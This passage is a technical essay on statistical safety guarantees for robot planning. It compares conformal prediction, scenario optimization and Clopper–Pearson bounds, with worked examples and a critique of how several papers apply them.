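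In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) lower the nominal level α when they compare conformal prediction with a test on fresh samples. But when they match conformal prediction to scenario optimization, they set the threshold using α = ε and still require confidence 1−β. At ε = 0.01, no finite threshold meets that requirement for any β below 0.13.

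Coppola and Mazo emphasise that α and ε are separate numbers and that the engineer must choose both before seeing the calibration scores. The binomial calculation treats r as fixed. If she places q just below an awkward gap after looking at the sorted errors, r depends on the same scores as q, and the formula for a fixed r no longer gives her confidence level.

Lowering α doesn't even out the errors between different kinds of people. The forecasts may be good for adults who walk steadily and poor for children who run. If children take 5 per cent of the walks, a threshold with V = 0.05 could fail for every child and never for an adult. Vovk's filter had a milder form of this problem, with average error rates of 9.1 per cent on spam and 3.6 per cent on legitimate email. When he ranked each kind of email only against calibration emails of the same kind, both rates were close to 5 per cent.

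The engineer could likewise calibrate one radius for adults and another for children, if the robot can tell them apart and she has enough walks of each kind. Vovk suggests at least about a hundred calibration samples in a typical category. This subdivision can't extend to every individual input. Vovk proves that when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees 1−α coverage at each input, whatever the distribution, must give infinitely wide intervals with probability at least 1−α.

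### Turning the threshold into a margin

So far, q only describes the forecasts. To make the robot safer, the engineer puts it into the constraint that the robot's route planner has to satisfy. Let z_t be the robot's planned position at step t, and suppose it has to stay at least 50 cm from the centre of the person's body. The planner doesn't know the true position y_t, so she requires a larger distance from the forecast:

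$$\lVert z_t-\hat y_t\rVert\ \ge\ 50+q\quad\text{for every } t .$$

If the forecast is wrong by at most q at every step, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert z_t-y_t\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert z_t-\hat y_t\rVert-\lVert y_t-\hat y_t\rVert\ \ge\ 50 .$$

With q = 35 cm, the robot treats the person as a disc of radius 85 cm around the forecast position. A breach of the 50 cm limit can occur only if the forecast error exceeds q, so the probability of a breach is at most V. It is usually smaller, because the person also has to stray towards the robot.

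*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses the same half-metre constraint as its example and extends the argument to other safety requirements. If the safety function changes by at most L units for each unit of error in the person's position, a margin of Lq is enough. A margin can also shrink a target. In the survey's task with noisy sensors, the robot had to come within 0.6 of each location, so the planner aimed to come within 0.6−q of the sensor reading.

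The planning problem doesn't have to be convex, because any route that stays outside the enlarged disc is safe whenever the forecast error is at most q, even if it isn't the shortest. But the planner has to find such a route, and a large q can block a narrow passage completely, leaving the robot with no route that the guarantee covers.

How the engineer combines the time steps strongly affects q. The 2022 planner calibrates a separate radius for each of T steps at level α/T, then adds up the failure probabilities. The survey compares this with a single score for the whole walk, using simulated pedestrians, 20 time steps, α = 0.05 and 596 calibration walks. At α/T = 0.0025, each radius is the largest of the 596 errors at its step, and all 20 forecast positions stayed within their radii for 99.4 per cent of new walks on average. The single score gave 94.6 per cent, close to the intended 95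 per cent, with smaller radii, so most of the extra space the first method reserves is unnecessary.

Forecasts usually get worse with time, so with a single score, the last few steps would set the same large radius for all 20. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the error at each step by a typical error for that step before taking the maximum, then multiply the resulting threshold by that typical error to get the step's radius. In their pedestrian example, they computed the typical errors from 50 additional walks.

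The robot can also replan at every step as it sees where the person has gone. The score is then the largest one-step-ahead forecast error, which is normally much smaller than the error 20 steps ahead. The guarantee still covers the whole run, but only if the planner finds a permitted route at every step. Lindemann and colleagues say the problem of always finding one has not been fully solved, although controllers that plan to a fixed end time, such as the one in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024), can handle it.

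All of this assumes that the robot's movements don't change how people walk. The 2022 paper defends the assumption for a cautious self-driving car, whose manoeuvres should have little effect on pedestrians' behaviour. It is harder to defend in a small room, where people step aside for a robot or stop to look at it. The engineer could record new walks with the robot present and recalibrate, but the new q would change the robot's routes, which may change the walks again. The survey describes a correction that lowers the coverage by an amount that grows with the difference between the distributions of walks in calibration and in deployment, which the engineer would need to estimate.

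### What fails when the calibration walks do a second job

The rank argument requires the new walk and the calibration walks to be interchangeable. They are not if the engineer has also trained the network on the calibration walks, because training reduced the errors on those walks but not on the new one. In the extreme case, the network memorises the calibration walks and forecasts them perfectly. Every score is then zero, and so is q, but nearly every new walk has some error. Coverage is therefore almost zero instead of 99 per cent, and the engineer cannot detect this from the calibration scores.

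Milder tuning does less damage but is easier to overlook. Suppose the engineer calibrates ten networks on the same 99 walks and keeps the one with the smallest q. If the ten are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, that network was only luckier on those walks, and the average V is 2.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent. In general, the average can be as high as ten times α, so she would have to divide α by ten, just as she divides β for a PAC guarantee. She can also choose the network on one set of walks and calibrate it on another.

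The same rule applies to the score. Lindemann and colleagues warn that the scale factors they divide the errors by must not come from the calibration set, since the scores would then depend on one another. The training walks can be used instead, because any choice made without the calibration walks preserves the symmetry. A poor choice makes q larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

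Vovk acknowledges that keeping the calibration walks separate has a drawback, since the training walks are used only for the forecasts and the calibration walks only for the threshold. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, uses all the data for both. It adds each possible outcome to the data in turn and retrains the model to decide whether that outcome belongs in the prediction set. This is impractical for a network that takes hours to train, and the survey uses only the split form.

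Any later update to the network also requires a new calibration. If the robot keeps learning from the people it meets, its forecasts may well improve, but q was calibrated for the old network. An update that reduces the average error can still make the forecasts worse for a few unusual walks, and those walks determine V. To restore the guarantee, the engineer has to freeze the updated network and calibrate it on walks that had no part in the update.

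## The case that the two are one method

The cascade with three margins and six discards needs 3,085 runs, and so does a conformal radius with eight calibration errors above it. The counts match because both methods use the binomial tail B(r+d−1;N,ε), and r+d−1 is 8 in both cases. The cascade has d = 3 and r = 6, while the conformal radius has d = 1 and r = 8.

O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that a conformal threshold is the solution of a scenario program with one variable. They also derive a scenario bound from conformal prediction. Lin and Bansal had linked the two methods in 2024, but O'Sullivan and colleagues object that the number of samples discarded in that earlier argument depends on the samples themselves.

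### A conformal threshold as a one-variable program

Treat the N recorded walks as scenarios, and let R_i be the forecasting network's largest error on walk i. The engineer discards r walks and looks for the smallest radius that covers the rest:

$$\min_{q}\; q\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_i\le q\ \text{ for every remaining walk } i.$$

The only variable is q, and each constraint function R_i − q is linear in q, so the program is convex no matter how complicated the network is. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) writes conformal calibration in the same form.

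With all N walks included, the smallest sufficient radius equals the largest error. If no two errors are equal, the walk with that error is the only support scenario, and removing it lowers the radius to the next-largest error. The cascade removes this walk, solves again and repeats until r walks are gone. It ends at the (N−r)th smallest error, which is the conformal threshold. Because each removed batch contains only one walk, r can be any whole number below N.

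With d = 1, the cascade's guarantee becomes P{V > ε} ≤ B(r;N,ε). For fully supported programs, it holds with equality if the discarded scenarios also violate every solution that the cascade finds after removing them. They do here, because each discarded error is larger than all the later radii. Hence

$$P\{V>\varepsilon\}=B(r;N,\varepsilon),\qquad V\sim\mathrm{Beta}(r+1,\,N-r).$$

Vovk's counting argument gives the same distribution, and both conformal guarantees follow from it. The distribution's mean is (r+1)/(N+1), so setting r = ⌊α(N+1)⌋ − 1 gives the marginal guarantee E[V] ≤ α.

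The binomial tail gives the calibration-conditional guarantee. In their theorem, O'Sullivan and colleagues take the shortcut of setting α equal to ε, so they compute r from ε by the same formula and accept whatever β results. A remark after the theorem lets the engineer choose r and ε separately. She needs this version for a safety requirement, because she can then reduce r until β is small enough.

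For a single threshold on a fixed score, the two methods return the same number, and V has the same distribution. Dietrich and colleagues also get identical reachable sets from the two methods when the parameters match, though they interpret the guarantees differently. The score must be fixed because a scenario program needs a constraint function that doesn't depend on the samples. If the engineer trains the network on the calibration walks, each R_i depends on all of them, and neither the scenario theorem nor the rank argument applies.

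The derivation does rely on a stronger assumption than the marginal guarantee needs, because the binomial tail requires independent walks, while the rank argument requires only exchangeable ones.

### A scenario design as a conformal prediction set

Going from conformal prediction to scenario programs is harder, because the design has already adapted to its samples. The runs that shaped the three margins all satisfy them, so their scores are zero or less, while a new run can have a positive score. The engineer therefore can't rank the new run fairly against the old ones. O'Sullivan and colleagues make the comparison fair by using full conformal prediction, which adds the new sample to the data before computing any scores.

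Let x* be the optimal design for N scenarios, and let δ be a new scenario. Solve the program again with all N+1 scenarios, call the solution x⁺, and score every scenario at x⁺:

$$R_i=g(x^{+},\delta_i),\qquad R=g(x^{+},\delta).$$

Since x⁺ satisfies all N+1 scenarios, no score is above zero. The active scenarios, which x⁺ satisfies with equality, score zero. At level α = d/(N+1), conformal prediction rejects δ if at most d of the N+1 scores, including R itself, are at least as large as R. O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that, for a fully supported program, it rejects δ exactly when the original design x* violates δ.

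In the ruler example, a new peg below the ruler doesn't move it. The two pegs that touch the ruler score zero and the new peg scores less, so at least three scores, including the new peg's own, are as large as the new peg's, and the method accepts it. If the new peg is above the ruler's old position, the ruler has to rise until it rests on the new peg and one other. Only two scores, again including the new peg's own, are then as large as the new peg's, and the method rejects it.

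The general proof also has two halves, and both use full support. Suppose first that x* satisfies δ. Adding δ can't improve the optimum, and x* is still feasible, so x⁺ = x*. Full support guarantees that d of the original scenarios are active and score zero. Together with δ, they give at least d+1 scores no smaller than R, so the method accepts δ. Without full support, it may reject a scenario that the design satisfies. For example, when only two points support the smallest disc around a sample, a new point just inside the edge has the third-highest score, and the method rejects it because d is 3.

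Now suppose that x* violates δ. Adding δ then changes the optimum, so δ is a support scenario of the enlarged program. It is also active, because otherwise one could move slightly from x⁺ towards x* and lower the cost without violating any scenario. Because the enlarged program is fully supported, it has only d−1 other support scenarios. If these are the only other active ones, d scores equal zero and the method rejects δ.

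The proof assumes here that the active scenarios are the same as the support scenarios, which full support alone doesn't ensure. Suppose the engineer records every negative score as zero, so that g becomes max(g,0). This doesn't change the program's feasible designs, optimum or support scenarios. But all N+1 scores now equal zero at x⁺, so the method accepts every new scenario, including those that x* violates. The result therefore also requires that at most d scenarios score exactly zero.

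O'Sullivan and colleagues further assume that the scores are independent and never repeat. Neither can be true of these scores, since all of them depend on x⁺ and the d active scenarios tie at zero whenever d is 2 or more. Fortunately, the rank argument doesn't need this assumption. However many ties there are, at most d of the N+1 scenarios can have no more than d scores at or above their own. By symmetry, δ is one of them with probability at most d/(N+1). Since the method rejects every scenario that x* violates,

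$$E[V]\le\frac{d}{N+1}.$$

The bound relies only on the half of the proof about violated scenarios, which requires only that at most d scenarios are active. The bound therefore also holds for the smallest disc, although the disc's conformal set can differ from its set of satisfied points.

Calafiore and Campi proved the bound for convex programs in 2005 without assuming full support. O'Sullivan and colleagues add the interpretation that the scenarios a design satisfies form a conformal prediction set. For a fully supported program with d active scenarios, checking whether g(x*,δ) ≤ 0 replaces the refitting that full conformal prediction usually requires.

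### Calafiore's lemma for designs with discards

O'Sullivan and colleagues allow no discards when they go from conformal prediction to scenario programs. Calafiore added them in a March 2026 paper that also gives a rule for dividing a risk budget among several thresholds. His argument is shorter and doesn't rank scores.

Consider a design rule that accepts samples of any size. From each sample it discards a set D of r scenarios and returns a design x. Among the scenarios it keeps is a smaller set C that determines the design. Calafiore's stability assumption requires that

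- x satisfies every scenario outside D, and
- removing any one scenario that is in neither C nor D leaves x unchanged.

The order of the samples must not affect which scenarios are in C and D.

Now add a new scenario δ to the N others and apply the rule to all N+1. Suppose that, in this larger sample, δ is not needed to rebuild the design (it isn't in C) and is not discarded as an allowed exception (it isn't in D). Removing δ then leaves the design unchanged, so the original N scenarios give the same design as all N+1. That design satisfies δ, because δ isn't in D. The original design can therefore violate δ only if δ belongs to C or D in the larger sample.

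By exchangeability, each of the N+1 scenarios is equally likely to be in C or D. If C never has more than d members, then

$$E[V]\le\frac{E\,|C\cup D|}{N+1}\le\frac{r+d}{N+1}.$$

When the cascade chooses three margins and six discards from 3,085 runs, the bound is 9/3086, or 0.29 per cent. The proof does not use convexity, which matters only because it keeps C small.

Most of the difficulty lies in the stability assumption, which Calafiore warns doesn't hold automatically for every way of discarding samples. It can fail even for the shortest interval that covers all but one of a set of numbers. For the numbers 0, 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.5, the best choice is to discard 9.5 and keep the interval from 0 to 8. The number 1 is neither discarded nor an endpoint, but deleting it changes the design, because the best choice is then to discard 0 and keep the interval from 5 to 9.5.

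The bound also fails. Suppose N numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They divide the line into N+1 gaps with an average length of 1/(N+1). After one discard, the shortest interval leaves out the two outermost gaps and either the gap between the two lowest numbers or the gap between the two highest, whichever is longer. The longer of these averages 1.5/(N+1), so the mean of V is 3.5/(N+1), which is more than the (r+d)/(N+1) = 3/(N+1) expected from two endpoints and one discard.

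The lemma still applies if the engineer counts every number that can affect the choice. These are the two lowest and the two highest, so the valid bound is 4/(N+1). O'Sullivan and colleagues' general formula for freely chosen discards includes the combinatorial factor and gives 6/(N+1).

Calafiore describes the value of this result as mainly interpretive, since scenario theory already included the mean bound for the standard convex cases. He derives no new tail law and says a sharp one would need stronger assumptions about the problem's structure.

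### The earlier link through compression

The idea that a few samples determine the design predates both papers. *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization* (Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros, 2014) derives scenario bounds from compression learning, the part of learning theory that studies rules whose output depends on a small subset of the data. Its argument bounds the whole distribution of V and shows what a sharp tail law requires.

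Choose any d of the N scenarios and build a design from them alone. If its violation probability is above ε, the chance that it satisfies all the other N−d scenarios is less than (1−ε)^{N−d}. The final design comes from one of these groups, but nobody knows in advance which one. Adding up the failure probabilities of all the groups gives

$$P\{V>\varepsilon\}\le\binom{N}{d}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-d}.$$

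This bound holds if every sample contains d scenarios that produce a design satisfying the whole sample, and the rule returns that design. But it is loose. For three margins, 1,905 runs and ε = 0.01, it is about 5.7, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Reaching β = 10⁻⁶ would take 3,648 runs.

The looseness comes from counting the same sample several times when more than one group produces a satisfactory design. If, with probability one, exactly one group does so, there is no double counting, and Margellos and colleagues obtain P{V > ε} = B(d−1;N,ε). Convex programs with exactly d support scenarios meet this condition. The exact law for these programs depends on having a unique compression set.

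A conformal threshold q also has a compression set, made up of the walks with the r largest errors and the walk whose error equals q. Calibrating on these r+1 walks alone, with r discards, gives the same q. If no errors are tied, no other group of r+1 walks gives a threshold that exactly r of the N errors exceed.

### From the mean to the tail

Applying Markov's inequality to the mean bound gives only a weak PAC guarantee, so an engineer who accepts that the two methods are equivalent for the mean still needs a separate argument for the tail.

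Ranking one new scenario can't supply that argument, because the chance that the design violates it depends only on the mean of V. Testing several new scenarios at once gives more information about V. Calafiore's September 2026 paper, *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, uses this to go beyond his March result.

Suppose that M new scenarios arrive, independent of one another and of the first N. For a given design, the probability that it satisfies all of them is (1−V)^M. Now pool the N+M scenarios. In a fully supported program, the design built from the first N satisfies all M new ones exactly when the pooled program's d support scenarios are all among the first N. By symmetry, the probability of this is the share of d-member groups that lie entirely within the first N, so

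$$E\big[(1-V)^M\big]=\binom{N}{d}\Big/\binom{N+M}{d}\qquad\text{for } M=0,1,2,\dots$$

As in Campi and Garatti's proof, the equations for all M together determine the distribution, which is Beta(d, N−d+1). The runs must be independent, because the product rule behind (1−V)^M doesn't hold for runs on a shared slippery floor.

The March lemma doesn't support this calculation. It shows only that a violated scenario must belong to C or D, and a scenario in C or D may not be violated. Its stability assumption also guarantees only that the design stays the same when one unneeded scenario is removed. C may change after that removal, so the assumption doesn't guarantee that the engineer can remove M scenarios one after another.

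In September, Calafiore therefore imposes two stronger conditions on the boundary, his name for the set of samples that determines the design. First, a design built from part of the data must satisfy all the samples left out if and only if that part contains the whole boundary. Second, deleting samples outside the boundary must leave the boundary unchanged. If the boundary always has s members, V follows Beta(s, N−s+1). Here s is r+1 for a conformal threshold and d for a fully supported program. For the cascade with full support, s = r+d gives the exact distribution for a slightly stricter set of accepted scenarios, and hence an upper bound for the final design.

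Identifying a few influential samples isn't enough to meet these conditions. In one of Calafiore's examples, N points fall at random on a circle, and a rule accepts everything except the largest gap between neighbouring points. Two points mark the ends of that gap, but V doesn't follow the law for s = 2. With 100 points, that law would give V a 26 per cent chance of being at most 1 per cent, but the 100 gaps add up to the whole circle, so the largest always covers more than 1 per cent of it. The two endpoints also fail to reproduce the rule's result, because the rule applied to them alone excludes the longer of the two arcs between them, which is normally the rest of the circle.

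The exact law also changes when the number of support scenarios varies from sample to sample. Suppose an engineer wants the smallest possible margin for straight stretches and another for turns, and the largest deviations on the two are independent. One run may set both margins, or two runs may set one each. With 20 runs, V averages 9.3 per cent in both cases. Using s = 1 when a single run sets both margins would give 4.8 per cent, about half the true value. If the number of support scenarios never exceeds s, the binomial tail for s is still an upper bound, and its mean for s = 2 is 9.5 per cent.

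The two methods are fully equivalent for a scalar threshold on a fixed score, and the equivalence extends to the mean violation probability of fully supported convex programs. But not every design with several variables follows the exact tail law of a conformal threshold. Sorting untied scores meets Calafiore's conditions automatically, while an engineer with several variables has to show that her design rule meets them or accept only an upper bound.

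### Calibrating several variables together

*Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti et al., 2026) turns the link into a practical method. The team includes Garatti and Campi from scenario optimization and Lindemann from conformal prediction. The method calibrates the shape and size of a prediction set together by applying the cascade to a convex program with d variables. With one variable, it reduces to split conformal prediction.

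The cascade's bounds on the mean and the tail apply unchanged to convex programs that are non-degenerate at every stage and have unique solutions. Lützow and colleagues obtain the exact Beta distribution only by also assuming that every stage is fully supported and that each support sample violates every solution that any d of the samples remaining after it could produce.

In both bounds, adding a variable has the same effect as discarding one more walk. With 3,085 walks, the engineer can calibrate one radius and discard eight walks, or calibrate three numbers and discard six. Three numbers can describe an ellipse around each forecast, which suits a person whose position is harder to predict along the direction of walking than across it. Split conformal prediction can use an ellipse too, but the engineer has to fit its shape on separate data before she calibrates its size.

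Lützow and colleagues tested the difference on forecasts of a vehicle's position at an intersection. They used 2,000 calibration points, with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, and repeated the calibration 500 times. For forecasts three seconds ahead, the ellipses from the joint method averaged 5.64 in area. Those from split conformal prediction averaged 6.82 when it used half the points for the shape, and 7.55 when it used three quarters. All these methods covered more than 95 per cent of the test points in every repetition.

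The joint method saved calibration data, but the choice of shape mattered more. The forecast errors fell into three clusters, and a single ellipse had to cover the empty space between them. When Lützow and colleagues used half the points to fit three ellipses and calibrated them with ordinary split conformal prediction, the average area fell to 2.79, about half that of the best single ellipse. The cascade can't calibrate a union of ellipses because the resulting program isn't convex.

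## The case for a plain test, and the dispute over counting violations afterwards

Calibration adjusts something, such as the radius around a forecast or the shape of an ellipse, but a finished controller may have nothing left to adjust. If the robot's network is frozen and the hospital requires a 30 cm clearance, the only remaining task is to find out how often the robot will come closer. Coppola and Mazo argue that this is a binomial proportion problem, which a confidence interval such as the Clopper–Pearson bound solves and conformal prediction does not. They add that several papers on the safety of learned controllers have confused the two.

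Clopper–Pearson bounds the rate at which the robot breaches a distance the engineer has chosen, while conformal calibration finds a distance for a rate she has chosen. Suppose 20 of 3,085 runs come closer than 30 cm. At β = 10⁻⁶, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the violation probability is 1.6 per cent. For a conformal threshold at ε = 0.01, she takes the ninth-largest score, which might be +8. She then knows, with the same confidence, that at most 1 per cent of runs come closer than 22 cm. This is useful if the furniture can be moved, but it doesn't answer the hospital's question about 30 cm.

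### Two runs and a score of 0 or 1

Coppola and Mazo make their case with a score that is 1 if a run breaches the limit and 0 if it doesn't. The engineer calibrates on two runs and allows one score above the threshold q (r = 1), so q is the smaller of the two scores. Let b be the unknown probability that the controller breaches the limit.

If at least one of the two runs was safe, q is 0 and the method predicts that the next run will be safe. That prediction fails with probability b. If both runs breached the limit, q is 1 and the method predicts a score of 0 or 1. This prediction can't fail, but it is uninformative because it includes both possible scores.

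The calibration-conditional guarantee for N = 2 and r = 1 is

$$P\{V\le\varepsilon\}\;\ge\;1-B(1;2,\varepsilon)=\varepsilon^{2},$$

where V is the probability that the next score falls outside the predicted set. Two runs can't support a strict limit, so take ε = 0.9, for which the guarantee is 81 per cent. Suppose the controller is terrible and b is 0.95. The prediction "safe" then has V = 0.95, which is too high, so V ≤ 0.9 holds only when both runs breach the limit and the method predicts everything. This happens with probability 0.95², or 90 per cent. The guarantee is met, and every one of its successes is an empty prediction.

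Coppola and Mazo checked this in simulation for 99 values of ε from 0.01 to 0.99, setting b half a per cent above or below ε each time and drawing 50,000 pairs of runs. With b above ε, the method reached its target coverage often enough to satisfy the theorem, but only by predicting every possible outcome. It always reached the target when b was below ε.

Suppose the engineer sees one safe run and one breach. The method predicts "safe", and she might conclude with 81 per cent confidence that b is at most 0.9. But b is 0.95, so she would be wrong. Coppola and Mazo infer that the theorem describes how often a set predictor reaches its coverage and gives no estimate of b.

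Coppola and Mazo's example is weaker evidence against conformal calibration than they suggest. With one breach in two runs and β = 0.19, the Clopper–Pearson bound they recommend solves 1−v² = 0.19, so v = 0.9. This gives the same interval as conformal calibration and is just as wrong. But β only limits how often such errors occur over repeated samples, and the conformal rule also stays within that limit. It predicts "safe" for this controller only if at least one run was safe, which has probability 9.75 per cent, below the 19 per cent limit. More generally, if b is above ε, the chance of an unjustified "safe" is at most β. A rule that reports "b ≤ ε" when q is 0 and no bound when q is 1 therefore meets Coppola and Mazo's own definition of a valid confidence interval.

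The conformal rule does waste information. If both runs are safe, the Clopper–Pearson bound falls to 0.56, while the conformal rule still gives 0.9 because the engineer chose that ε beforehand. This is a good reason to prefer Clopper–Pearson for a fixed controller. The 0/1 score also makes the conformal rule look less informative than it is when it can't certify safety. With a score in centimetres, the rule would give a distance, such as the 22 cm above, rather than a prediction that includes every outcome.

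### Neural reachable tubes

Much of the dispute concerns *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023), a study of which starting states allow a system to stay safe. The states from which it can't stay safe, however well it is steered, form its backward reachable tube. The standard way to compute the tube uses a grid over all states, which becomes impractical beyond about five state variables. DeepReach, a toolbox that Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, trains a neural network to approximate the tube instead.

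The main example has three cars that drive at constant speed and can only steer. Each has two position coordinates and a heading, so the state has nine variables. Two cars collide if they come within 0.25 units of each other. The network assigns every state a value that estimates the smallest clearance the cars can keep with the best possible steering. It also supplies a steering policy. If the network were exact, every state with a positive value would be safe. Since it isn't, Lin and Bansal keep only the states whose value is at least some level ℓ. Raising ℓ gives a smaller set with fewer mistakes.

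To verify one such set, they draw N states from it independently, simulate the cars from each state under the network's own policy, and count the k states that end in a collision. They then report an ε that satisfies

$$B(k;N,\varepsilon)\le\beta .$$

An optimal controller would do at least as well as the network's, so the bound also applies to the share of the set that truly belongs to the reachable tube.

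For one set, k was 731 and N was 3,684,118, an observed rate of 0.0198 per cent. Lin and Bansal report that at least 99.979 per cent of the set is safe with 90 per cent confidence. For most of the paper they use β = 10⁻¹⁶, and with that value the same counts give an upper bound of 0.0265 per cent on the unsafe share.

Lin and Bansal's earlier method accepted a set only if none of the sampled states was unsafe, so a few bad states could rule out a large region. For the three cars, it certified a safe volume of 0.56 at a safety level of 99.999 per cent. Their new method tolerates some unsafe samples, which raised the volume to 0.81 and lowered the safety level only to 99.974 per cent. For a fixed set with a steady rate of unsafe states, a larger sample size N also tightens the new method's bound, whereas under the old rule it only made an unsafe sample more likely.

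They then tried to improve the sets by retraining the network on simulated outcomes. Overly cautious errors counted a thousandth as much as dangerous ones, and a separate validation set was used to choose which version of the retrained network to keep. They looked for the largest set that was at least 99.99 per cent safe, again with β = 10⁻¹⁶. For the three cars, the volume of this set rose from 0.782 to 0.800.

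The gain was larger for a rocket with six state variables, where the safe states are those from which it can reach a landing zone. The volume rose from 0.334 to 0.366. Much of the recovered region consisted of states from which the rocket leaves the part of the state space used in training. The network's value estimates for these states were wrong, but it still steered the rocket well from them. When Lin and Bansal added no-go zones beside the landing zone, the original network yielded no set that met the target, while the retrained one yielded a set with a volume of 0.19.

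Lin and Bansal derive their inequality twice, once from Campi and Garatti's 2011 theorem on discarded scenarios and once from split conformal prediction. They also prove that split conformal prediction reduces in general to a scenario program with discards. They say that, to their knowledge, this is the first proof of a strong relationship between the two fields.

### A discard count that depends on the samples

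O'Sullivan and colleagues, Coppola and Mazo, and Dietrich and colleagues all object that Lin and Bansal set two parameters, r and α, after seeing the samples, although the theorems they cite require both to be fixed beforehand. In the scenario derivation, Lin and Bansal discard every sampled state that led to a collision, so the number of discards r equals the observed number of collisions k. In the conformal derivation, they set α = (k+1)/(N+1), which also depends on k.

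This objection does not apply to the general proof of equivalence, where the user first chooses α, which then determines r = ⌊α(N+1)⌋ − 1. The proof uses the same one-variable program as the later proof by O'Sullivan and colleagues. Lin and Bansal are therefore correct that a conformal threshold solves a scenario program, but they err in applying this result to the collision counts.

One of their theorems fails as a result. It states that the safe share of the set follows a Beta distribution with parameters N−k and k+1. But the set was fixed before sampling, so its safe share is a fixed number that the samples provide evidence about. The Beta distribution describes a different quantity, the share of states on the safe side of a threshold that moves with the samples while r stays the same.

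A remark after that theorem has the same problem. It gives (N−k)/(N+1) as a lower bound on the probability of safety, in the manner of a marginal guarantee. Suppose exactly 0.02 per cent of the set is unsafe. A sample of 3,684,118 states would then contain about 737 collisions on average. Whenever the count is 735 or lower, which happens in nearly half of all samples, the supposed lower bound is above the true probability of safety.

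Choosing r after seeing the scores can also spoil the PAC guarantee for a threshold. Take two runs again, now with a continuous score that is positive when the run is unsafe, and a controller that is unsafe in half its runs. With β = 0.1, the binomial tail gives ε = 0.684 for r = 0 and ε = 0.949 for r = 1. If the engineer fixes r, her claim about the threshold is wrong in exactly 10 per cent of samples. Suppose instead that she counts the unsafe runs, discards those, and places q at the largest remaining score. Her claim is then wrong in two situations:

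- Both runs are among the best 31.6 per cent, so that q is too low for the claim at r = 0. This has probability 0.100.
- One run is unsafe and the other is among the best 5.1 per cent, so that q is too low for the claim at r = 1. This has probability 0.051.

Together they total 15 per cent, 1.5 times what β allows. If both runs are unsafe, no score remains and she makes no claim.

### Why a fixed set can use the observed count

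In the same example, the engineer could have made the more modest claim of bounding the probability that a score exceeds zero, rather than q. That probability is the controller's violation probability. It is 50 per cent here, below both 68.4 and 94.9 per cent, so the modest claim is never wrong. Lin and Bansal's final result is a claim of this kind. They state only that at most a share ε of the original set is unsafe, and never use the threshold their derivation produces.

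For one set fixed in advance, B(k;N,ε) ≤ β holds exactly when ε is at least the Clopper–Pearson bound. The inequality in their theorem is therefore correct, although their proof isn't. The violations can be counted afterwards because the Clopper–Pearson bound covers every possible count with a single β.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) state the bound in this form in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. They estimate a policy's failure probability from the number of failed runs and identify the result as a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. They also describe a second test of whether a policy is safe often enough, which fixes a rank in advance and checks whether the score at that rank is at most zero. They say the two tests are equivalent.

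One of their experiments shows why. A simulated walking robot called Ant must keep its body within a permitted range of heights for a whole run, with probability at least 70 per cent. With ten runs, ε = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the binomial tail is 0.149 for one failure and 0.383 for two, so r can be 1 but not 2. The engineer can check whether the ninth-smallest of the ten scores is at most zero, or count the failures and check whether the Clopper–Pearson bound is at most 0.3. Either way, she accepts the policy if and only if at most one run fails. Vincent and colleagues applied the counting test to 20 policies, with 1,000 fresh batches of ten runs each. When a policy missed the 70 per cent requirement, they accepted it less than 20 per cent of the time, as the theory predicts.

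The fixed-rank test compares a conformal threshold with zero. If an engineer repeats it on the same runs for every possible ε, choosing the rank for each ε from the binomial tail, the smallest ε that passes is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the violation probability. She doesn't have to divide β among these tests, because a sample that passes at one ε also passes at every larger one.

Coppola and Mazo attribute to Vincent and colleagues the claim that calibration-conditional conformal prediction reduces to the Clopper–Pearson interval for 0/1 scores, and say that the two-run example disproves it. A single conformal prediction set, computed at one fixed level, is not a Clopper–Pearson interval. But the whole family of fixed-rank tests does yield one, and the two-run example does not contradict this. Coppola and Mazo leave open the possibility that another formulation of conformal prediction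 could solve the binomial problem, and the fixed-rank tests seem to be such a formulation.

Neither Lin and Bansal nor Vincent and colleagues appear to have published a reply. In their abstract in the poster listing for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Coppola and Mazo still deny that this use of conformal prediction provides valid safety guarantees. That is right for Lin and Bansal's Beta distribution but too strong for their bound on a fixed set.

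### The price of a threshold bound that holds for every count

An engineer may still want to set a threshold according to the observed count and state a bound for the adjusted set. Dietrich and colleagues work out one way to do this. With K samples, the count can take K+1 values, from 0 to K, and they give each value its own conformal guarantee with failure probability β/(K+1). The chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so all K+1 guarantees, including the one for the observed count, hold together with confidence 1−β.

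The resulting bound on V is the 1−β/(K+1) quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k+1 and K−k. The Clopper–Pearson bound for the original set is always lower because it is the 1−β quantile of the same distribution.

Dietrich and colleagues measured the difference on the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system that can behave chaotically. They estimated the reachable set by fitting an ellipsoid to 1,500 sampled end states, then tested the ellipsoid on fresh samples with β = 10⁻⁹. The table gives averages over 50 trials.

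| Test samples K | Clopper–Pearson bound for the original set | Conformal bound with β/(K+1) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% | 24% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% | 15% |

Dividing β loosens the bound only modestly because the bound depends on β through its logarithm. Dividing 10⁻⁹ by 1,501 gives about 7 × 10⁻¹³, which raises ln(1/β) from 20.7 to 28.0. The divisor is greater for the larger sample, but the bound rises by a smaller proportion. The averages imply that about 5 of 1,500 samples and about 52 of 15,000 fell outside the set, an observed rate of around a third of a per cent in both tests. In the larger test this rate makes up nearly half of the Clopper–Pearson bound, so the allowance for sampling error, which is the part that depends on β, matters less.

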